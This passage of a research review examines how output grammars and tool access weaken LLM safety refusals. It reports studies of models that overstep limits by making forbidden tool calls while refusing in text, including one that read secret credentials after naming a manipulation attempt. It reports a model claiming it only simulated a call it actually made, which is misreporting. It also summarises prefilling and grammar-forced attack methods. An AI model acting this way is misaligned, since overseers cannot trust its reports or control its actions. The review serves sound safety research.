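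The same mechanism can remove behaviour that has nothing to do with safety. Some open-weight models begin a tool call with a special tag. According to *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), these models cannot generate that tag while a JSON grammar is active, so they cannot call the tool. This failure is not evidence that writing JSON uses up the capacity for calling tools.

### When the grammar includes a way to decline

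Adding a refusal to the list of allowed values makes declining possible, but the model may still decline less often than it would in free text. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to the opening of a sentence explaining that it won't choose, 0.20 to the options and 0.10 to the word "None". Without the constraint, it declines 80% of the time. If the grammar allows only the options and "None", it declines 0.10 / 0.30 = 33% of the time, because the grammar blocks the wording it was most likely to use to decline.

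Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured an effect of this kind in a harmless setting. Three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, had to choose one of ten tools for a user's request or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Lee used 200 requests in English and Korean, and tested each with and without a suitable tool. Both the prompt and the grammar always allowed "None".

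The grammar restricts what the model can write and also ends the answer after a single name. Comparing only free and constrained answers would not have separated these two changes, so Lee added a third condition in which the model could write anything but had to stop after one line. The prompts were identical in all three conditions.

Compared with free answers, constrained decoding clearly reduced correct abstentions in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and clearly increased them in none. For the smallest model in English, adding the grammar to one-line answers cut correct abstentions from 59.0% to 35.5%. It also raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0%, so the grammar pushed the model towards naming a tool whether or not one was suitable.

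The same model did the opposite in Korean. Limiting answers to one line lowered the score by 20.0 points, and the grammar restored 19.5. Most of this recovery came from making the output readable. Across the experiment, the grammar turned 698 wrong abstentions into correct ones, and 545 of those had previously contained no readable answer. A study that counts unreadable answers as failures to abstain could therefore appear to show that constrained decoding makes a model more cautious when it has only made the answers readable.

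Lee also recorded how much probability the model had placed on first tokens that the grammar forbade. Below about 0.48, this probability did not predict how much the grammar degraded the answer, but above that it was a strong predictor. This is consistent with how masking works. However, the result may not apply to safety refusals in the leading commercial models, because abstaining from a tool call is different from refusing to do harm and the models Lee tested are far smaller.

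### Why the first tokens matter

Masking the opening of a refusal does more damage if a model cannot easily refuse later in the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the models of the time often could not. They tested mainly Llama-2-7B-Chat and an early Gemma model on 330 harmful instructions. Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

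The opening words of a refusal accounted for much of the safety. Qi and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training only needed to make it start one.

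Qi and colleagues then compared the trained and base models' predictions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can therefore make a harmful answer very unlikely by suppressing only its first token, without changing how likely the rest is once that token appears. Qi and colleagues suggest that normal training methods encourage this because people who write example answers do not start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Also, when developers train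 a model by scoring its own answers, a model that opens with refusals rarely produces a harmful opening for them to penalise.

To measure the consequences, Qi and colleagues prefilled the model's response with the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples of responses that begin harmfully but turn into refusals, mixed with ordinary harmless instructions. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after this training.

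| Harmful tokens already in the answer | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

After the extra training, graders on a general helpfulness test preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. So a 7-billion-parameter network had enough capacity to learn to refuse from an unusual starting point without losing much else.

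Prefilling is a harsher test than an enforced format because it puts harmful content in the answer, while an opening brace is neutral and leaves the model free to write something harmless. The percentages in the table therefore do not estimate the effect of JSON, but they show that a model can depend heavily on its usual opening words, which a JSON grammar blocks.

### Later work on shallow alignment

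*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a reason for the concentration on early tokens. It argues that once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict most of what follows, so the later tokens give training little to correct. The paper proves that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions (how strongly they respond to a change in the parameters) is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. This bound shrinks as the model becomes more certain of a token, so the model learns less from that token.

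Lyu and colleagues' measurements support their argument only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the start of both refusals and harmful answers, but they count probabilities of around 0.5 as high. With ε at 0.5, the bound equals C, which rules out nothing. They acknowledge that the pattern in their data is weaker than the one their proof assumes.

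*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow alignment to weak training signals at later positions. It finds that the base model's preferences persist mostly on formatting and structural tokens. Safety training may therefore have changed little about how a model continues once it is writing such tokens, although this finding does not come from measuring refusals in JSON.

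Lyu and colleagues also conclude that training a model to refuse deeper into its answer is not enough. The model should be able to stop writing harmful text at any position. This matters for long forms, where the harm may become clear only in a later field.

Another approach keeps the safety decision early without relying on a stock phrase. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers. The divergence this training causes spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Under constrained decoding, this would help only if the grammar allowed the assessment or applied only to the answer after it.

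### Teaching a model to decline in code

Attack research has confirmed that constrained decoding can lead models to fulfil harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to safety training that teaches refusal almost entirely in prose. When the grammar of a programming language rules out prose, the model has to respond in code, and it has not learned a safe way to do that.

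Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CodeShield, teaches the model a second way to decline. For each of 2,000 malicious coding requests, they trained the model to prefer a prose refusal to harmless code, and harmless code to harmful code. The model should then refuse in prose when it can, and write code useless to the attacker when only code is allowed. The harmless code was unrelated to the request and came from an ordinary collection of programs. They used many different programs so that a narrower grammar could not easily exclude this response.

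CodeShield was compared with training on the same requests but with only prose refusals as the preferred answers. The table shows each model's average attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of malicious requests while software forced its output to follow a Python grammar. It also shows the share of ordinary programming problems each model solved at the first attempt.

| Model | ASR, original | ASR, prose refusals only | ASR, CodeShield | Problems solved, original | Problems solved, CodeShield |
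|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% | 68.6% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 53.7% | 46.9% |

Prose refusals worked well when the models could use them. Without a grammar, this training lowered the ASR of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 28.4% to 5.4%. With the grammar, the same model still had an ASR of 77.4%, because the grammar blocked prose refusals and the training had not taught it a substitute. The other two models improved more under the grammar, perhaps because the training also marked harmful code as the worse answer.

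CodeShield lowered LLaMA3-8B's score on ordinary problems by 6.8 percentage points, but training on prose refusals alone lowered it further, to 45.2%. The loss therefore did not come from learning to be safe in code, and it does not show competition for capacity. Qwen2.5-7B solved slightly more problems than before. Both kinds of training also included 40,000 ordinary coding tasks, which may have hidden some damage or caused some of the gain.

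The original ASRs also need some caution. A language model graded the answers, and people agreed with it on 87% of 100 sampled answers. Zhang and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts only code that does what the malicious request asked for. For LLaMA3-8B without extra training, this rate was 35.2% without the grammar and 32.9% with it, even though the ordinary ASR rose from 54.5% to 66.7%. Forcing this model to write code led to more answers that the grader considered harmful, but not to more code that worked as requested. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the stricter rate rose from 22.1% to 54.1%.

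CodeShield also remained effective when Zhang and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it, with ASRs between 4.4% and 12.6%. Its main drawback is that unrelated code does not look like a refusal, so a program that receives it cannot determine whether the model declined the request or misunderstood it. A user with a legitimate request would also get a useless answer with no explanation.

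### How commercial providers return a refusal

A separate channel for refusals avoids this problem. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as all relying on constrained decoding, but the three companies handle refusals differently.

OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field because a refusal may not fit the developer's schema. A program can check that field before it reads the answer, and show the user the explanation. OpenAI attributes these refusals to the model in one part of its guide and to its "safety system" in another, so a refusal in this field is not clear evidence that the model itself refused. If a content filter stops the answer partway, the response has a different label and may contain incomplete JSON.

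This channel covers refusals for safety reasons. OpenAI warns that in other cases the model will try to follow the schema, and may make up values if the input has nothing to do with it. Developers can tell the model to return empty values when the input is unrelated. Every field must be required and the model can't add its own, so the developer decides whether the model can decline within the schema, for example by letting a field accept "null".

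Anthropic gives a refusal priority over the schema, so the response may not be valid JSON. The refusal arrives as a successful response, not an error, and a program that ignores the stop reason could mistake it for a broken answer. The grammar does not apply to Claude's thinking, the reasoning it writes before its answer, so Claude can consider in prose whether to refuse even when its answer must be JSON. Anthropic does not let developers combine JSON outputs with prefilling.

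The stop reason does not always reflect a decision by Claude. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several current models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, have safety classifiers that can decline a request. A classifier is a separate check, so it can override an enforced schema even when a grammar limits Claude's tokens. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists refusals written by the model as a different type, which come back as ordinary text without the special stop reason. It is unclear how a refusal of this type gets past an enforced schema.

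Google relies more on the developer's schema and on filters. In the best practices and limitations of *Structured outputs*, Google does not mention a separate field for refusals. It tells developers to check for answers that fit the schema but are wrong. The schema can offer a choice between differently shaped objects, so a developer could make one of them a refusal with a reason. Without that option or a suitable text field, Gemini has no obvious place to put a refusal.

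Google's filters work outside the schema. Google's *Safety settings* explains that a blocked request fails with an error code giving the reason, and the program receives none of the blocked content. The adjustable filters, which cover categories such as hate speech and dangerous content, are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Protections against the most serious harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on. By default, then, blocking many harmful requests depends on Gemini itself refusing and on the schema leaving room for a refusal.

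These differences limit what tests of commercial models can show about formatting and refusal. A low attack success rate under an enforced schema may come from a separate classifier or filter that the schema doesn't constrain, and a high one may come from a schema that gives the model no way to refuse. Researchers can avoid the first problem by running open-weight models without any outside filter, but people who deploy models that way need to provide a way to refuse themselves.

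## Does a refusal learned in text carry over to tool calls?

A refusal learned in text carries over to tool calls only in part. Models that refuse a harmful request in chat often make the corresponding tool call when a suitable tool is available, and some write a refusal and make the call anyway. In the main studies the model could write prose, call a tool or do both, so the lack of a place to refuse can't explain these failures.

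### Refusing in words while making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. Each model acted as an assistant in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law, with four or five simulated tools that returned made-up records. In seven scenarios per field, a user tried to obtain protected data or get the model to take a forbidden action. Every scenario ran under three system prompts: a neutral one, one with added safety instructions and one that encouraged tool use. Removing errors and duplicates left 17,420 runs, including 3,887 harmless ones as a control.

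Fixed rules, not a language model, classified whether a call was forbidden. The rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of all harmless runs, but 14.2% of DeepSeek's.

Cartagena and Teixeira use "GAP" for a run in which the model attempts a forbidden tool call but its final message is a refusal that reveals no personal data. Under the neutral prompt, this happened in 2% of Claude's harmful runs and 21% of GPT-5.2's. In some runs, GPT-5.2 masked sensitive values such as dates of birth in its text but included them in full in the tool call.

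The paper's most striking figure is a conditional rate:

P(forbidden call | refusal in text) = runs with both / runs with a refusal in text

Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 harmful runs, about a third of the total, and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those (79.3%). Those 211 runs make up 28% of all its harmful runs under that prompt. It attempted a forbidden call in 84% of all the harmful runs, so a written refusal was almost no guide to whether it had attempted one. Among runs with a text refusal, the rate of forbidden calls was 7.2% for Claude and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models.

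These figures are harder to interpret because Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, which comes after all the tool calls. A model could therefore fetch the data, recognise that it was protected and then decline to pass it on. The forbidden access would still have happened, but the model would not have contradicted an earlier refusal.

Claude's low rate is also largely due to how rarely it used tools. Under the neutral prompt, it made no calls in 74% of harmful runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, only 11 to 24% had no forbidden calls, depending on the model. Not calling a tool is often the right way to refuse, so this doesn't show that the models are equally unsafe.

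To explain their results, Cartagena and Teixeira propose a "dual pathway hypothesis", in which models choose text and tool calls through partly separate processes and safety training has mostly shaped the text. They had no access to the models' internals and present this only as a hypothesis. Their results with different system prompts suggest that the separation is far from complete. With safety instructions added, GPT-5.2 made no forbidden call in 73% of harmful runs, up from 31%, and the other five models improved too. Across the six models, 219 GAP cases remained, but a few sentences of instruction had stopped many of the calls. The safety prompt had a similar effect on GPT-4o in multiple choice, and competing objectives explain both results in the same way.

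Some of the models' written reasoning also suggests that unsafe runs reflect priorities rather than a capacity shortage. In one run, Claude identified the request as an attempt to manipulate it and listed reasons not to help. It then tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. A capacity shortage that stopped Claude from noticing harm would not produce a run like this. A keyword classifier labelled 222 of 254 unsafe Claude runs as the same kind of case, in which Claude recognised a risk and went ahead, but the classifier is crude and its error rate is unknown.

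### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoided the ordering problem by comparing separate runs. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. The prompts came in matched groups of three: a plain chat request, a version with tools available, and a version with tools and more pressure to comply. Five open-weight models each received 384 harmful groups.

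The models received tool descriptions in a standard schema and could reply with text or a tool call. Twenty fixed rules identified unsafe calls, such as a request for protected health data or a transaction without the required approval. They flagged only 1.4 to 3.4% of harmless runs. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the chat answers were refusals.

The main measure was the share of requests refused in chat for which the same model made an unsafe call when it had tools.

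| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal, ordinary wording | Unsafe call after a chat refusal, added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command-R-7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made more than twice as many unsafe tool calls. Added pressure made little difference compared with the gap already present under ordinary wording. In one example, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a search for a restricted legal file and would not carry it out, but the log contained the call.

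Larger models did not consistently do better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen but worse than the 7-billion-parameter Command-R. But Command-R's figure is misleading because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The five models also come from five developers, so differences in training could hide an effect of size.

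Safety reminders in the system prompt again helped, lowering the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% with a neutral prompt to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

The experiment did not separate the effect of tool access from the effect of wording. The tool versions of a request often named a tool, while the chat versions did not mention tools, so the wording may account for some of the unsafe calls.

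*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared models with and without tools, using the same prompts and rules. The models handled bank transfers under a limit of $1,000 per transaction and a ban on splitting payments to get around it. Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules when it could only write text. With tools, it attempted or made forbidden transfers in 12 to 85% of runs, depending on the kind of request. Mistral 7B did so in 0 to 76% of runs.

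Different wording can't explain that result, but the scoring differed between the two conditions. A model can give bad advice in either condition, but it can break a rule by acting only when it has tools. The requests were also ordinary business tasks, so Yu and colleagues measured obedience to a company rule more than refusal to do harm.

### The refusal signal when tools are available

Gupta and colleagues then computed a refusal direction for each of the five models from chat prompts, using the activations just before the first token of the answer. The refusal signal is how far a prompt's activations lie along that direction. With tools available, the signal on harmful requests fell in Qwen, Mistral, Command-R and Gemma, but not measurably in Llama.

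A weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five models, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that led to an unsafe call has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the weaker signal helped cause the unsafe calls by using activation patching, which copies a value from one run of a model into another. They set the signal in each tool run to its level in the matching chat run, then counted how many unsafe calls disappeared.

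| Model | Unsafe calls reversed | Reversed by a safe call | Reversed by making no call | Unsafe share of remaining calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% | 93% |
| Command-R-7B | 34% | 6% | 29% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% | 96% |

In four of the five models, most unsafe calls remained. Gemma is the exception, but its 90% figure is based on only about 40 unsafe calls. Llama's figures are also uncertain, because it made unsafe calls on 61% of the prompts in this test but only 29% in the main experiment.

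In most reversals, the model made no call. That is good when the request is harmful, since withholding the call is part of refusing. But other tests suggest that the direction affects tool use in general. When Gupta and colleagues strengthened the signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama, the models also stopped making 87 to 90% of their calls on harmless requests. A smaller increase worked better in Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful prompts without reducing harmless calls.

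The results also cast doubt on whether the direction represents refusal in every model. Removing it should make a model refuse less, as it did in Command-R, Mistral and Llama. But removing it raised chat refusals from 78% to 94% in Qwen, and an adjusted version of the test raised them from 66% to 100% in Gemma. Removing the direction also cut Qwen's unsafe tool calls from 46.0% to 23.5%, although restoring the signal had reduced them too. Both changes may have reduced unsafe calls only because they disrupted Qwen's tool use.

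Arditi and colleagues had proposed a check for this problem. Removing a refusal direction should barely change a model's predictions on harmless requests, with a KL divergence below 0.1. Command-R's direction passed with 0.04, but the other four failed, and Gemma's reached 11.34. The internal results are therefore most reliable for Command-R, where restoring the signal reversed about a third of the unsafe calls, though there were few of them.

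The shared-capacity explanation predicts a weaker refusal signal if handling tools uses up a resource that refusal needs. Mismatched generalisation also predicts a weaker signal, because a model that learned to refuse mainly in chat may produce one in a setting its safety training rarely covered. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not vary the number or complexity of the tools.

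The signal may have weakened less than it appears. Gupta and colleagues computed a second direction from the tool prompts and compared it with the one from chat. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, but only 0.39 in Command-R and 0.21 in Llama. In those last two models, some of the information about harm may have moved to a direction that the chat measurement misses.

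### Shortage or unfamiliar setting?

A better test adds the parts of a tool setting one at a time. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, did this with eight open-weight models and harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for models that act through tools. On average, the models refused 92% of the tasks in ordinary chat and 94% when the system prompt described the model as an autonomous assistant but offered no tools. The refusal rate fell to 69% when the tools were visible, even though the request was for a prose answer, and to 53% when the request was for a tool call.

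The system prompt in the 69% condition still included an instruction to use tools. Without that instruction, the average refusal rate was 77%, well below the rate in chat. The models were now making harmful tool calls without being told to use tools, and despite a request to answer in prose, so neither obedience to a format instruction nor the burden of a required format can explain those calls. However, the tasks described actions that suit a tool, and the scoring differed between conditions: Rodríguez and colleagues used a language model to identify refusals in chat but checked for the relevant tool call when tools were visible.

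Their models also allow a fairer comparison of sizes because three families appear in two sizes each. The table shows refusal rates in chat and on requests for a tool call.

| Family | Smaller model, chat | Smaller model, tool call | Larger model, chat | Larger model, tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B, 32B) | 97.1% | 53.7% | 96.8% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B, 70B) | 94.1% | 9.6% | 89.2% | 60.7% |
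| Gemma-4 (12B, 31B) | 93.5% | 78.0% | 94.5% | 67.3% |

The larger Llama model lost much less refusal than the smaller one, as the shared-capacity explanation predicts, but the larger Qwen and Gemma models lost more than their smaller counterparts. Larger models therefore did not consistently keep more of their refusal behaviour, though three pairs are too few to show whether size helps in general.

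Rodríguez and colleagues also measured whether the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when they had tools. A direction computed from chat prompts separated the two almost as well in tool prompts (AUC 0.76 to 0.91) as in chat (0.81 to 0.95). But at the same measured level of harm, models refused less often when they had tools, and the difference was greatest for requests with lower measured harm. Rodríguez and colleagues describe this as a higher threshold for refusal.

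Adding tools shifted activations along the harm direction, but no more than along a typical random direction. The change in the models' internal state was broad, not specific to the harm signal. Tools also affect more than safety, and *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) cites evidence that a tool worsens answers to questions that don't need one.

These measurements are evidence against the idea that a shortage of capacity stops models from recognising harm. A shortage could still affect whether models refuse once they recognise harm, but a higher threshold for refusing could equally come from training that rewards models for using the tools they are given. Rodríguez and colleagues did not establish which stage of training raised the threshold.

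*Tool Specifications Matter* provides more direct evidence on load because it separated the length, form and meaning of tool descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat but only 3% when the prompt also contained a role description, tool-use instructions and tool descriptions. The table shows how well the model's refusal direction, derived from chat, separated harmful from harmless requests under different prompts.

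| Prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.927 |
| Chat with extra text to match the length of the tool prompt | 0.916 |
| Full tool prompt, descriptions in a schema | 0.740 |
| Same tool descriptions as plain text | 0.885 |
| Schema kept, meaningful words replaced with nonsense | 0.776 |

The extra text had almost no effect, so prompt length does not explain the loss. Most of the loss disappeared when the model received the same information without the schema, and most of it remained when the schema contained nonsense. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern. The study suggests that schemas become a cue to act because training on tool use repeatedly pairs them with action.

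The learned cue is a simpler explanation than shared capacity, because even a schema with no usable meaning weakened the signal. Shared capacity could still explain the result if schemas are harder to process than plain text, but testing that would require schemas of increasing complexity, which the study did not include.

The study's remedy, SafeKeep, first asks the model to judge the request using plain-text tool descriptions, and gives it the schemas only if it judges the request safe. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. A version that kept the schemas during the safety check worked less well, so the plain-text format contributed to the improvement. Separating the safety check from the tool call might also relieve a shortage of capacity.

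### Training on text refusals

If text and tool calls shared no safety mechanism, teaching a model to refuse in text would not change its tool calls. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested this with seven open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model had one tool for fetching a web page. The harmful prompts asked the model to use a given page for one of 296 harmful purposes, and the harmless prompts asked it to summarise the same page.

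Some caution carried over without any extra training. The models fetched the page for 95 to 100% of the harmless requests and 8 to 90% of the harmful ones, depending on the model. In 33.6% of the harmful calls, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. These refusals are stronger evidence of a mismatch between what a model writes and what it does than refusals in a final message, because the model had probably not yet seen the page when it wrote them.

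Fetching a page does no harm by itself, so Nawal and colleagues also graded the answers. When a harmful request led to a call, 74.5% of the answers were harmful on average. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers to most of the others using what it had learned in training.

Nawal and colleagues then computed a text-refusal direction from runs without the tool and pushed the models' activations along it at the point where each model either called the tool or didn't. Compared with an equally strong push in a random direction, this reduced harmful calls by 71.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33.3 in Hermes-3-8B and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, but increased them by 11.9 in Qwen2.5-7B. The test was uninformative for the other three models, because either the random push had already moved their call rates as far as they could go or there were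 almost no calls to prevent. The researchers also chose the strength of the push separately for each model, so the effect sizes are only exploratory.

In the training experiment, each model learned from 80 harmful requests paired with short text refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. None of these examples included a tool. The table shows how often the models called the tool on the 296 test requests.

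| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B, Hermes-3-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B made fewer harmful tool calls after learning to refuse in text, and they still made calls for 94.9 to 99.0% of harmless requests. These three models had enough capacity to refuse more while keeping nearly all of their ordinary tool use. The transfer was incomplete, since they still made calls for 28 to 51% of harmful requests.

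The other four models gave no clear result. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also stopped calling the tool for almost a fifth of harmless requests. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling it altogether, and Qwen produced repeated tool-call tokens. The training contained no tool calls to maintain the skill, which is a more likely cause of the loss than a shortage of capacity. Llama-3.2-3B is the smallest model, but the much larger Granite lost all of its tool use.

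Hermes-3-8B is a further-trained version of a Llama-3.1-8B network, so it has the same architecture and number of parameters as Llama-3.1-8B. Yet the same refusal examples lowered harmful calls by 54.8 points in Hermes and 19.6 in Llama. Earlier training must account for much of that difference, but some of it could be chance because Nawal and colleagues ran the recipe only once per model.

Training on both refusals and tool use may avoid the losses. In *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter model that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard learned from examples of completed tasks, safely avoided hazards and outright refusals. It completed 49.7% of ordinary tasks and avoided causing harm in 66.3% of risky ones. The refusal examples accounted for most of the gain in safety. Further training on task completion alone raised the success rate to 54.2%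 and lowered the avoidance rate by 2 points, to 64.3%. A fairly small model therefore became better at completing tasks while still avoiding harm almost as often, although it used mouse and keyboard actions rather than structured tool calls.

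## Does formatting use up capacity that a model needs for other work?

Formatting can make a model worse at hard reasoning and at writing, but the loss varies widely between models, and a shortage of capacity is only one possible cause. The studies that measured this loss tested reasoning, writing and choice of answers, not refusal. They are still the most direct tests of whether formatting competes with other work during a single answer, because researchers can compare a model's answers to the same question with and without a format.

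### Early results

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Stricter formats generally led to larger losses on reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of school mathematics problems in free text and 74.7% when the prompt also asked for JSON. When the prompt specified a schema as well, it solved only 49.3%.

Some of the losses occurred because the model gave its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not help it find the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this every time in JSON mode when the task was to join the last letters of several words. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

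Will Kurt disputed these results in a blog post. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), he argued that the prompts for free and structured answers were not comparable, and found that structured output improved performance on the same datasets.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with ten models and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). They tested the six open-weight models with free answers, with a prompt that requested a format, and with the same prompt plus constrained decoding. Across three reasoning tests, these six models gave 72 combinations of model, test and format.

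Accuracy changed significantly in 39 of the 72. In 36 of those, accuracy fell even when the prompt only asked for the format, and in the other three it fell only when the format was enforced. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by only another 1.6 points, even though it raised the share of validly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%.

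Five models also wrote worse when they had to use LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. A grader scored their work 4.8 to 15.7 points lower. Removing the markup before grading made little difference, so the lower scores were not just a reaction to the LaTeX commands.

If a model performs worse when asked for a format, even without constrained decoding, the cause must be how the network responds to the request. The network may be short of capacity, but it may also have learned to answer differently when a prompt mentions JSON. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured answers were shorter than the free-form answers to the same questions, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong when the length changed most, in either direction. Some models may therefore reason worse in a set format because they write down less of their reasoning.

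Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that enforcing the output format had a large effect on very small models, and argues that these models have little capacity to spare for formatting. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn meeting requests into JSON calendar entries. It produced valid JSON every time, with or without enforcement, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%.

The errors do not seem to come from a general shortage of capacity. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the length of the meeting. In one, the model entered 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting but got everything else right. A model with too little capacity for the task would probably make a wider range of mistakes. On Ray's other tasks, enforcement lowered the accuracy of two Qwen models but raised that of SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of similar size.

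### Stronger models and heavier schemas

If formatting uses up capacity, models with more spare capacity should lose less. In Lee and colleagues' results without enforcement, the larger model lost less in both families with two sizes (5.8 points against 6.6 for Qwen3, and 0.9 against 3.5 for Olmo 3). Across families, size predicted the loss poorly. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, lost 3.4 points, fewer than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, although it started from a much lower score.

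Recent closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt only asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average than in free text, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. Outsiders can't tell whether the newer models have more capacity or better training in structured output.

One result suggests that a format's effect on performance depends on the model's training. GPT-5.4-nano did slightly better at mathematics with enforced JSON than in free text, but its score fell by 59.4 points with enforced XML, where it often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of working out the problem. With the same XML prompt and grammar, GPT-5-nano, an older model, solved 86.7% of the problems, while GPT-5.4-nano solved 29.5%. XML is not much harder to write than JSON, so Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-nano's training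 in structured output concentrated on JSON and did not carry over to XML.

Fan makes the most direct case for a shortage of capacity. An elaborate JSON schema comes with long instructions, which might confuse a model even without the JSON, so Fan wrote a prose version of the prompt. It required the same analysis, such as the known values and a check of each step, but in ordinary text. The table shows accuracy on hard competition mathematics.

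| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | Elaborate JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

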